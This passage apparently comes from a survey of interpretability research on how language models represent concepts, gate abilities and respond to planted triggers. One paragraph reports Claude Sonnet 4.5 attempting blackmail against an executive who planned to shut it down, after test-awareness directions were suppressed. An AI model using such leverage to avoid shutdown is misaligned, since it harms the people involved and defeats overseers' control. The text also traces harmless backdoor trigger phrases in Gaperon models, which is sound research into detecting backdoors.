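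Exchanges worked less reliably in larger tests. Gurnee and colleagues tried four questions on each of four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. They used 12 ordered pairs of concepts per kind, for a total of 192 trials. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 when the edit was made at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Exchanges tended to fail when the original concept's direction was only weakly active before the edit.

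A claim that the reading changed also depends on whether the successes fall on the same pairs. The 192 trials consist of 48 pairs with four questions each. The 76 successes could come from 19 pairs that passed all four questions, or they could be spread across all 48 pairs with none passing all four. If the reading changed, a pair's answers should change together, so the number of pairs that pass all four questions is more informative than the overall success rate.

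The passage experiments used a wider range of tasks. Across eight passages, exchanging the language changed the answers on essentially every trial, both for direct questions and for questions that required a further inference. It had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a sentence in another language, although the word for the language appeared in the lens readings about as often during those tasks as during the questions. The model seems to hold information about the language in more than one form, and the exchange changed only the form it uses for reports and flexible inferences.

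However, the researchers made this exchange only on the question's tokens, so a model continuing the passage could attend directly to the unedited Spanish. The line-length experiment partly answers this objection, because it made the exchange at every position. But number words were essentially absent from the lens readings when the model was only continuing the text. Exchanging two coordinates near zero hardly changes the activation, so it's unsurprising that the line breaks stayed the same. The experiment shows that the model can keep to a line length without using these directions, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the count the model does use.

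### When a changed answer is only an associated word

Even several different answers could come from output promotion if they are all words associated with the new concept. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda considers a general direction for "Frenchness" that combines with a direction for "capital city" to give Paris. The two could simply add, like the concept of largeness and the French features in the earlier example. If a Chinese direction replaced the French one, "Beijing" would be promoted both as a word associated with China and as a capital, and would become the top answer without the model looking up the capital of China. Hugo, "Bonjour" and the franc could be promoted in the same way, since all are strongly associated with French.

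Timing provides some evidence against this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged either an unspoken intermediate concept or the final answer, at different depths. Exchanging the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier, as we'd expect if the model computes the answer from the intermediate. If both directions worked through a shared "Frenchness", they should have taken effect at about the same depth. Nanda finds this explanation unlikely for that reason, but reports that in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two exchanges worked about equally well on some prompts.

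Answers with little connection to the new concept are more convincing. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6, and the letter S has no special connection to sixty-five characters. In a larger set of 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the expected answer rank first in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Another experiment gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching its choice. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt. Swapping the two concepts changed the model's answer from A to B and from B to A. Neither letter means "repeat" or "switch", so the model seems to be using a strategy rather than producing a word associated with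 the concept. A history that ended in B would make the test stricter, because "switch" should then lead to A.

The researchers also asked how much of a concept's effect the lens directions account for. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, and split it into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part explained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Exchanging that part alone changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions.

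### What survives when the lens directions are suppressed

Exchanges test one concept at a time, but Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed whatever concepts were most active. At each token position, in a band of layers, they found the ten most active lens directions and set the activation's component along each to zero. They left alone the directions for any words among the unedited run's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not just stop the model from saying its answer.

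They tried this on 14 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Effect of strong suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, classifying sentiment, judging grammatical acceptability |
| Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
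| Depended on the format | Arithmetic word problems, which survived much better when the model wrote out its steps |

Accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The researchers conclude that the model can still parse and classify text without these representations, but can't do flexible reasoning that depends on unstated concepts. The arithmetic result fits this conclusion, since written steps can replace concepts the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

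However, the tasks also differ in whether the model has to produce words of its own. It does in all seven that failed, while in all five that survived, the prompt contains the answer or the task has a small set of labels. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens protects the next word but not later words. Suppression may therefore have damaged the model's ability to find words for its response as well as its reading of the text. Offering four possible answers to each two-step question would help separate these effects. If accuracy still fell, the missing concepts would matter for reasoning and not just for wording.

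A related difficulty affects an experiment on whether Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. In a fictional scenario, the model worked as an email assistant and learned compromising information about an executive who planned to shut it down. Suppressing lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" cut the share of replies that called the situation a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The natural interpretation is that the model came to read the scenario as real.

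Nanda points out that the edit might just have stopped the model from writing sentences like "this is a test" in its reasoning, where they could influence what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail even in the roughly 52 of 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the later rate of 7%, about four of those runs would have included an attempt. A direct comparison would ban the same words from the output without changing any activations. If blackmail rose just as much, the original experiment would be evidence about the model's response, not about how it read the situation.

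### Readings that no single token can name

The lens has one direction per token, but many readings of a text have no single-token name. Barez and colleagues note that if the lens shows "photo", a researcher can't tell whether the model is representing photographs or photoperiodism, the response of organisms to day length. An exchange may therefore fail because the researcher edited the wrong direction, rather than because the model ignores the concept. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the lens favours some kinds of direction over others, so a concept's absence from the lens's list is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

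*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the method to phrases. If the lens shows "black", the model proposes completions such as "black hole". The extended method then finds a direction for each phrase by having the model keep the phrase in mind while it reads an unrelated sentence, and compares these directions with the original activation.

They tested the directions by exchanging concepts in 2,400 trials on each of five open models. A trial succeeded if the new answer entered the model's ten most likely tokens and the old answer left them. Full exchanges succeeded in 15.7–59.4% of trials, depending on the model and the lens, while random directions of the same size succeeded in 0.8–1.6%. Removing the old concept without adding a new one rarely produced the new answer. Because each prompt had only one question, the trials show that the directions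 supply content but not that they change a whole reading.

Gong and colleagues also give an example in which the reading seems to change while the response stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The method detected the concept "contradiction between the statements" in that puzzle and "youngest person" in the consistent one. Detecting these concepts in the activations doesn't establish that the model interprets the puzzles differently. A researcher could test this by swapping the two concepts and then asking the model whether all the statements can be true.

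Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". In the replication, Nanda and two colleagues found these tokens in the lens readings of ambiguous sentences. One example was a line about a drummer boy, where a line break suggested a song or poem. Words for the genre appeared soon afterwards. Subtracting the phrases' directions made the model worse at working out the context. The phrases don't name a particular interpretation, so they might mark a gate that starts the process of interpreting. The results are preliminary, and Nanda warns that subtracting a direction can also just damage the model.

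Even with better names, a list of active concepts doesn't show how they relate. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same concepts but have different readings, and only a question about who chased whom would reveal which reading the model had adopted. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suspect that the model gives its concepts more structure than the lens can show.

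### A checklist for claims about construal

1. Write down the proposed new reading and the answer it implies to each of several questions. Include answers that have no close association with the new reading, such as a digit or an option letter.
2. Ask each yes-or-no question in both directions, and calculate h and r from the two margins.
3. Add questions about the same text that don't depend on the reading. If their answers change too, the edit is not specific.
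4. Edit the tokens of the text and leave the question alone. When comparing two directions, add both at the same positions.
5. Keep the edit and its strength the same for every question, and count the texts for which all the dependent answers change together.
6. Measure logits before the model writes anything. If the result depends on longer replies, compare the edit with a ban on the same words in the output.
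7. Include a task that uses the property without naming it, such as continuing the passage. If only direct questions change, limit the claim to those questions.
8. Repeat the test with natural values. For example, take the activation from a context where a remark is sarcastic and insert it where the same remark is sincere.

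## Gates that release or withhold an ability

A language model can have an ability without using it, or act as if it had an ability it lacks. For example, it may decline to name an athlete's sport even though it has stored that fact, or name a sport for an athlete it has no information about. A gate could determine whether the model attempts an answer, while content features determine the answer. Researchers have looked for this division in factual recall, in reasoning, and in models whose developers planted a trigger phrase.

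### Why a model invents facts about an unfamiliar name

When Claude 3.5 Haiku is used as a plain text predictor, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about anyone of that name, but a sentence like this usually ends with a sport, so it predicts one. When a user asks in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologises that it can't find a record of him.

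Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit behind the apology. It centres on a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant says it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant excite this group, so it is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names excite it further, while features for known names and known answers suppress it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the features for Jordan activate the known-name features, which leave the "can't answer" group weak or inactive, and the model replies "Basketball".

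In the toy model's terms, the apology is the default response, and recognising the name opens the gate. What the model remembers about the person is the content. If the gate opens for someone about whom the model remembers nothing, it should guess. The interventions mostly fit this prediction:

| Question | Intervention | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Apology |
| | Activate known-answer features | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
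| Michael Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| | Activate unfamiliar-name features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | None | Apology |
| | Activate known-answer features | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | A famous paper that he did not write |
| | Strongly suppress known-answer features | Refusal |

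The Batkin result is the most informative. If the known-answer features carried facts about Jordan, activating them should have made the model usually answer basketball. It named random sports instead, which suggests that these features release an answer without specifying it. The question supplied the category, since a separate group of sports features was already promoting sports as answers while the model apologised.

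The mechanism can fail without any intervention, as it did for Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active on his name, apparently because the name was familiar, even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers.

Two results suggest that the circuit is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' natural activations.

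Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in smaller open models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They tested the model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some sparse-autoencoder latents were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The best unknown-entity latent responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the best known-entity latent responded to the correct names.

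They then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost every time, while adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, which suggests that the model uses this direction even without steering. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

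The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which reduces every other signal to about 45% of its usual strength. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents at the same strength.

### Where the facts come from

Gemma 2 2B has attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that copy facts from the name to the last position of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the known-entity direction at the name increased this attention, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced it, even for famous people. A gate can work by changing attention. A feature that only promoted apologetic words at the end of the prompt would not change where these heads attend.

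If the recognition features only open the gate, other features must supply the facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) tests this with "entity cells", units that each respond to one entity. It took 109 questions that the model could answer within five attempts, replaced the name in each with "X", and activated the missing entity's cell at that position. The model recovered the right answer to 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when the placeholder received the average state for many entities and 1.8% when it received another entity's cell.

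These cells behave like content features, because a correct answer requires the cell for the right entity. Choosing a separate strength for each entity may have inflated the 63.3% somewhat. A stricter test would check whether the wrong cell makes the model give facts about the other entity, as a content swap should.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's internal states for real and fictional names in otherwise identical sentences. At layer 28, the states for real names pointed towards associated words, such as "alternating current" for Tesla, while those for fictional names pointed only towards fragments of the name. This is evidence about what can be decoded from the states, not about what the model uses. It does fit the random sports in the Batkin experiment, since opening the gate can't release a fact that the model has never stored.

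### Later tests of the name gate

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives some of the clearest support for a link between familiarity and refusal. Brzezinka asked a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, about Polish people and places while steering it along a familiarity direction in one layer at varying strengths. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. Refusal rates changed steadily with steering strength, although averaging over questions could hide sharp thresholds in individual questions.

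Unfamiliar names do not lead to refusal in every model, though. Brzezinka could decode the difference between real and invented Polish names in all four model families tested, but only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, normally refused. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers to questions about obscure entities. Evidently, a model can represent that a name is unfamiliar without having a later component that turns this information into a refusal.

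Even within Gemma-4-12B, familiarity explains only some refusals. Among well-known athletes, the few that the model refused to discuss mostly had low familiarity scores. Among obscure and invented athletes, the score barely predicted which questions the model refused, although late layers contained a strong signal of the coming refusal. So there is at least one more step between recognising a name and deciding to answer.

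Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a conflicting result in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A linear probe separated real from invented names perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fiftyfold did not change how often the model refused. The difference between the average activations for invented and real names also gave a direction that separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it reduced refusals.

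The two sets of findings on Gemma 2 2B may be compatible, because a feature in layer 22 comes after the fact-copying heads in layers 18 and 20. If unfamiliarity acts partly by reducing those heads' attention, editing a layer-22 feature would come too late to change that attention. That feature might record that the name is unfamiliar without passing the information on. Repeating the amplification at the name's position in an earlier layer would test this explanation.

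How often a model invents an answer also varies with the type of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. For some relations, such as a landmark's country, a single linear map plus a constant converts the model's representation of the subject fairly accurately into its representation of the answer. The conversion is less accurate for others, such as a company's chief executive. The models invented answers more often for relations that the map fitted better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

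If an unfamiliar name alone closed the gate, the relation should make little difference. One explanation is that answering and refusing compete, and answering becomes more likely when the relation makes a plausible answer easy to produce. However, the evidence is only correlational, and the relations also differ in how concentrated their plausible answers are, so a country is easier to guess than an executive's name.

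*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also centres on competition, in this case between answering and abstaining. It studies ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no available answer, for example because a supporting document is missing. The researchers took the highest logit of any token that starts an answer, subtracted the highest logit of any token that starts an abstention, and divided this margin into direct contributions from attention heads and MLPs. Up to about 80% of the way through the models, the contributions mostly favoured answering. The contributions that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to outweigh the earlier ones.

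This looks like the reverse of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default, but many of the questions here contain no unfamiliar names. The method also measures only each component's direct effect on the logits, so an early gate that works through later components would show up late or not at all.

The removal results also do not fit a simple contest between two groups of components. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components they had classified as promoting an answer, the models switched from abstaining to answering (31.7%) much more often than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). If these components only pushed towards answering, removing them should have produced more abstentions. The models also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so the components probably carry information about whether an answer exists.

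*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a control that challenges the gate interpretation more directly. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering along any of three directions turned most invented answers into replies that began like a refusal, typically with "As". Only about a third of these replies went on to refuse, and the rate was about the same when Kazei forced the same opening without changing any activations. The steering may therefore have only promoted the opening word. Steering the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction does not seem to affect the model's knowledge of the facts.

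It is also unclear whether the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku stop the model from retrieving or using a fact, or raise the score of "I apologize" above that of any sport. Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit from the first word of the apology, and their description of the apology pathway as outvoting the sports pathway fits either explanation.

Researchers have tested name recognition by activating features, removing directions and varying their strength, but they have not yet run the interaction contrast or the crossed test. For the contrast, a researcher could hold the "can't answer" group at its Batkin level while asking about Michael Jordan and Serena Williams, and measure the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "tennis". The choice of name should have little effect on this difference if the group is a gate, but its usual effect if the group only promotes an apology.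 For the crossed test, a researcher could ask the Batkin question while inserting recognition features from the Jordan run and factual features from the Williams run, with "tennis" as the predicted answer.

### What training for reasoning adds

Reasoning models, also called thinking models, write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers make them by training an existing base model further, and they usually solve many more mathematics problems than the base model does. The training could teach new methods, such as checking an intermediate result, or it could change the gates that control when the model uses methods it already has.

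Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested it by building a hybrid of the two models:

1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences, which sorted the steps into 5 to 15 categories, such as numerical computation.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.
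3. The hybrid then solves new problems. The base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along.
4. Wherever the two models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it without steering.
5. Where they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. A small network sets the strength.

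The score is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On the MATH500 benchmark, for example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1% of the problems, the reasoning model trained from it solved 95.8%, and the hybrid solved 81.8%. The hybrid closed about 60% of the gap between the other two models.

The results for nine pairs of models, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, depended on the method of training:

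| How the reasoning model learned | Pairs | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts | 4 | 76% | 5–12% |
| Distillation, which trains the model to imitate another model's solutions | 4 | 8% | 12–24% |
| Distillation followed by reinforcement learning | 1 | 20% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues report a figure of 11% for distilled models, which matches the average over only two of the benchmarks. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation changes the methods themselves.

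The vectors fit the role of a gate in one respect. The same few vectors served every problem, so they can't contain a particular problem's numbers or answer, which the base model must have supplied. Controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs also show that the choice of vector matters. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap, compared with 20–28% with randomly chosen categories, and with random vectors it did worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered −8% of the gap in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one.

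But the hybrid steers only where the reasoning model would write something different, and some of those places are probably where the base model is about to make a mistake. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the reasoning model's ability to detect errors, rather than from timing alone, even if the vectors contain no mathematics. Steering at positions set by a simple rule, such as the end of each sentence, would show how much of the improvement depends on this ability.

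The vectors could also work by promoting the first word of a step, since they were trained to predict the reasoning model's next token. A word such as "Wait" might be enough to make the base model check its work. Kazei's control could test this by having the hybrid write the reasoning model's preferred word at each point of disagreement, without adding a vector. If this recovered as much of the gap as the vectors do, the vectors would not need to select an internal computation.

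The hybrids of distilled models may recover so little because the base model lacks the necessary methods, or because the training failed to find good vectors. A crossed test could show which. Three of the reasoning models come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so a researcher could match their categories and combine the timing from one pair with the vectors from another. If the distilled model's timing worked well with vectors from the reinforcement-learning pair, the problem would lie in the distilled pair's own vectors.

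### A signal that only one model reads

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives another possible explanation for the failures. It studies backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries a different one, often after writing "Wait". The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B and a distilled reasoning model trained from it on the same reasoning texts, and recorded activations in layer 10 shortly before each backtracking event. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average of these activations to get a direction.

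The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, so the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking. The effects of steering were very different:

| Direction taken from | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The response depended on the model that received the signal, not on the model that supplied it. In the toy model, setting G to 1 has no effect if nothing downstream reads G or if the computation f is missing. Training may therefore create a gate by connecting an existing signal to a computation it did not previously control.

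When Venhoff and colleagues used the same pair of models, the hybrid recovered essentially none of the gap. The two studies found their vectors by different methods, so a poor choice of vector is a less likely explanation for the failure. The base model may lack the component that would respond to the vector.

Ward and colleagues also tested whether the direction promotes backtracking words directly. The base model's layer-10 direction did not align with the unembedding vectors for "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The layer-10 direction is therefore unlikely to promote those words directly, although it could activate a later feature that promotes them. The main measure of backtracking was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which partly reflects wording and not only the change of approach.

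The direction is probably one of several inputs to backtracking. It was active throughout the reasoning texts, including many places where the model did not backtrack, and some backtracking occurred without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though less than the direction did. Removing the direction from the reasoning model would test whether backtracking normally depends on it. A researcher could locate the component that responds to the direction by replacing the base model's later layers with the reasoning model's, a few at a time, until steering began to work.

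### How a planted phrase switches the output language

In the cases so far, researchers had to infer what opens the gate, but they know this when the trigger was planted. The training data for Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, included harmless triggers. When the Latin-sounding phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" follows an English text, the models continue the text in French. Another phrase switches the output to German.

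*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. It replaced the trigger's input vectors with noise, which made the model continue in English, and then restored one activation at a time from a run with the trigger intact. The outcome measure was the average logit of a set of French words minus the average for a set of English words.

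Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information about the phrase to its last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. A probe trained on ordinary French and English classifies the text there as English, but corrupting the position in any layer stops the switch. The final MLP accounts for about 63% of the effect and raises the French logits directly.

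The mechanism responds to particular words more than to their order. The model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the intact phrase, but on only 12% when the phrase's nine tokens were in random order. When whole words were reordered instead, four of the five other orders still worked at least 96% of the time.

The type of corruption affected some measurements. Random noise produced degenerate text in six of ten examples, so the study repeated its main tests with common English words in place of the phrase. Most results changed little, but in layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words, probably because the noise also disabled the later heads that read the phrase.

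Finding where the signal travels does not identify the features that carry it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation, and scored each by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector. They then tested control in two ways, by steering prompts without the trigger and by ablating features on prompts with it. Results from individual autoencoders in Gaperon-8B included:

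| Features | Best F1 | Target language after steering, without the trigger | Target language before and after ablation, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | No fall |
| French, residual stream, layer 15 | 1.00 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| German, residual stream, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% or less | 92% → 0% |
| French, residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | 3% or less | 71% → 77% |

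The attention features detect the trigger perfectly but don't control the switch. They may be by-products of the phrase that no later component uses, or parts of a redundant signal. Features in the last layer mostly follow from an output language that has already been set. Only the residual-stream features in the middle of the network have a large effect on the output. Someone who looked for the trigger mechanism only by testing which features detect the trigger could easily remove the wrong one.

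The German features show why induction and suppression need separate tests. Ablating them stops the switch to German, but adding one of them to an ordinary prompt does almost nothing. Antoun and colleagues suggest this may be because less than 1% of the model's training text was German. That explanation seems less complete given that an autoencoder trained on text without the triggers contained a different feature that made the model write German 93% of the time. Editing one feature can therefore be enough to switch the model to German, but each feature that responds to the trigger may carry only part of the signal needed.

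Some features in the larger model respond to both phrases. In 13 of the 27 layers that allowed a comparison, the French and German searches selected at least one feature in common. A feature equally active for both phrases can't determine which language to use. It might open a gate for switching languages, while other features supply the target language as content, or it might only detect an unusual Latin phrase. Ablating only the shared features would help distinguish these possibilities. If they are a gate, both triggers should fail and the model should continue in English.

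Researchers have tested the trigger with restored activations, ablation and steering, but they mainly measured which language the model wrote in. They have not shown that these interventions leave the subject of the text unchanged, as they should if the signal is only a gate. The restored activations always came from the same English text they were inserted into, so they could have carried the next word as well as the language. Taking the activations from a different text that contains the trigger would separate these possibilities. If the signal is only a gate, inserting activations from a text about cooking into a text about football should make the model continue in French about football.

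Even then, the signal might only raise the score of every French word, just as the single neuron that makes Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese might only raise the scores of Chinese words. The interaction contrast could test this in the middle layers, before the final MLP raises the French logits. A crossed test could combine the shared features from a run with the German trigger and the language-specific features from a run with the French trigger. If the shared features determine only whether to switch, the model should write French.

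## When one feature plays both roles

A feature's role may depend on the circuit that reads it and on the task, so that the same feature is a gate for one circuit and content for another. The tests so far classify features as if each had the same role wherever it occurred, in which case one good experiment would be enough to establish that role. If the role does vary, each new task needs its own experiment.

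### The case for relations

A model's judgement that a request is harmful can be either content or a gate. If the user asks whether the request could cause harm, the answer reports the judgement, so the judgement is content. If the user makes the request, the same judgement can start a refusal whose wording comes from elsewhere, so it acts as a gate. The harmfulness direction in the reply-inversion experiments had both effects. The feature can stay the same across the two prompts because different circuits read it.

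Even an obvious gate can be content for some purposes. A radio's on-off switch gates the sound, but its position also shows whether the radio is on. A researcher could test whether the direction that selects between text and memory also plays both roles by setting it to "use the text" and asking the model which instruction it received. If the reply depends on the setting, the direction is content for that question.

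Philosophers of representation often tie what an internal state represents to its causal role. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says that a state represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Whether the system uses a state depends on the task, which favours the relational view. But the criteria don't separate gates from content features. A gate for "trust the text" tracks the instruction, and later layers use it. It can also be wrong, since a researcher can open it when the prompt says to ignore the text. The gate therefore represents something by these criteria, even though it supplies no content to the computation it controls.

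In some computations, there is no more reason to call one input the gate than the other. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. B₁ is 1 if the objects in one pair match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ is defined the same way for the other pair. When B₁ is 1, the output copies B₂, and when B₁ is 0, the output reverses it. B₁ therefore determines whether the output copies or reverses B₂, and B₂ does the same for B₁. Raising B₂ from 0 to 1 changes the output by +1 when B₁ is 1 and by −1 when B₁ is 0, so the interaction contrast is 2. But neither variable has a closed state that makes the other irrelevant.

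Measured roles can also reverse between tasks, as they did for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Guo and colleagues therefore deny that a role is a "fixed anatomical label". The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because an MLP layer writes many features and different ones may matter in the two tasks. A reversal measured for a single feature direction would be more convincing.

### A switch or a two-valued content feature?

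The way GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" fits both descriptions. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The name mover heads use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The signal might be a gate that selects between two routes, one that copies whichever name came first and one that copies whichever came second. It might instead be content, a position that a single copying operation looks up.

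Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a direction for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped its value between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause, and the model then gave the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Both descriptions predict this result, and they agree on several other interventions too:

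| Intervention on the Mary and John sentence | Gate between two routes | Position for one lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in the signal from a sentence with the names reversed | Mary → John | Mary → John |
| Do the same with a donor about two other people | Mary → John | Mary → John |
| Change Mary to Anna, with the signal pointing to the first name | Mary → Anna | Mary → Anna |
| Change Mary to Anna, with the signal pointing to the second name | John → John | John → John |
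| Disable the heads that copy the first name | Only answers from the first position fail | Answers from both positions fail |

Only the last intervention distinguishes between the descriptions. As before, the researcher should hold the known backup heads at their original values. Existing evidence about the circuit favours the content description, because the same name mover heads attend to either position depending on the signal.

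### The case for kinds

Some small sites nevertheless keep the same role over a wide range of inputs. Setting one direction to either of two fixed values determined whether the model answered from the text or from memory across many questions, and similar directions worked in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The gate heads for reporting an injected concept worked on new concepts and words in three model families. This regularity would be surprising if roles depended entirely on the circumstances.

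A defender of kinds can also accept that a role involves a relation. A key is defined by its relation to a lock, but keys are still a useful kind of object because knowing that something is a key tells us what to expect of it. By that standard, gates are a kind if knowing that a feature is a gate in one task helps predict its role in other tasks. Geiger and colleagues cite some related evidence that internal variables found with linear methods help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. One such task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might change the currency.

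Showing that a component works with many contents doesn't settle the dispute, because any gate should do that. The two views differ on other tasks and other downstream circuits, where there is less evidence and the results are mixed. The authority direction transferred poorly from questions about colours to questions about materials, and the text-or-memory direction did little to reduce errors caused by strong expectations. Finding similar components in several model families is also limited evidence, because researchers searched each model separately for components with the effect they wanted. It suggests that training often produces such components, but not that a component has this role in every task.

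The relational view therefore fits the evidence better, although some features have a stable role within a broad class of prompts. For those features, "gate" is a convenient label, provided the researcher says which class of prompts it covers.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Another objection applies to the experiments themselves. Distributed alignment search rotates a model's activations to find coordinates that behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if any invertible function φ can replace the rotation. The researcher applies φ to an activation, replaces some of the new coordinates with a donor's, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to the model's own coordinates.

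They proved that some φ makes any network match any algorithm perfectly under such swaps, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

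Roughly, φ can compute any variable in the algorithm from the activations, because they are unique to each input and so identify it. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new values to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network. With a flexible enough map, an algorithm in which the instruction gates the text would fit perfectly, and so would one without a gate.

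The experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond networks that meet these assumptions. Sutter and colleagues took an algorithm with one two-valued variable for the order of the names, much like the signal in GPT-2 small, and fitted it to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million or more learn the task. Yet a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly in models of every size when their weights were still random. The largest model began to master the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, while a linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

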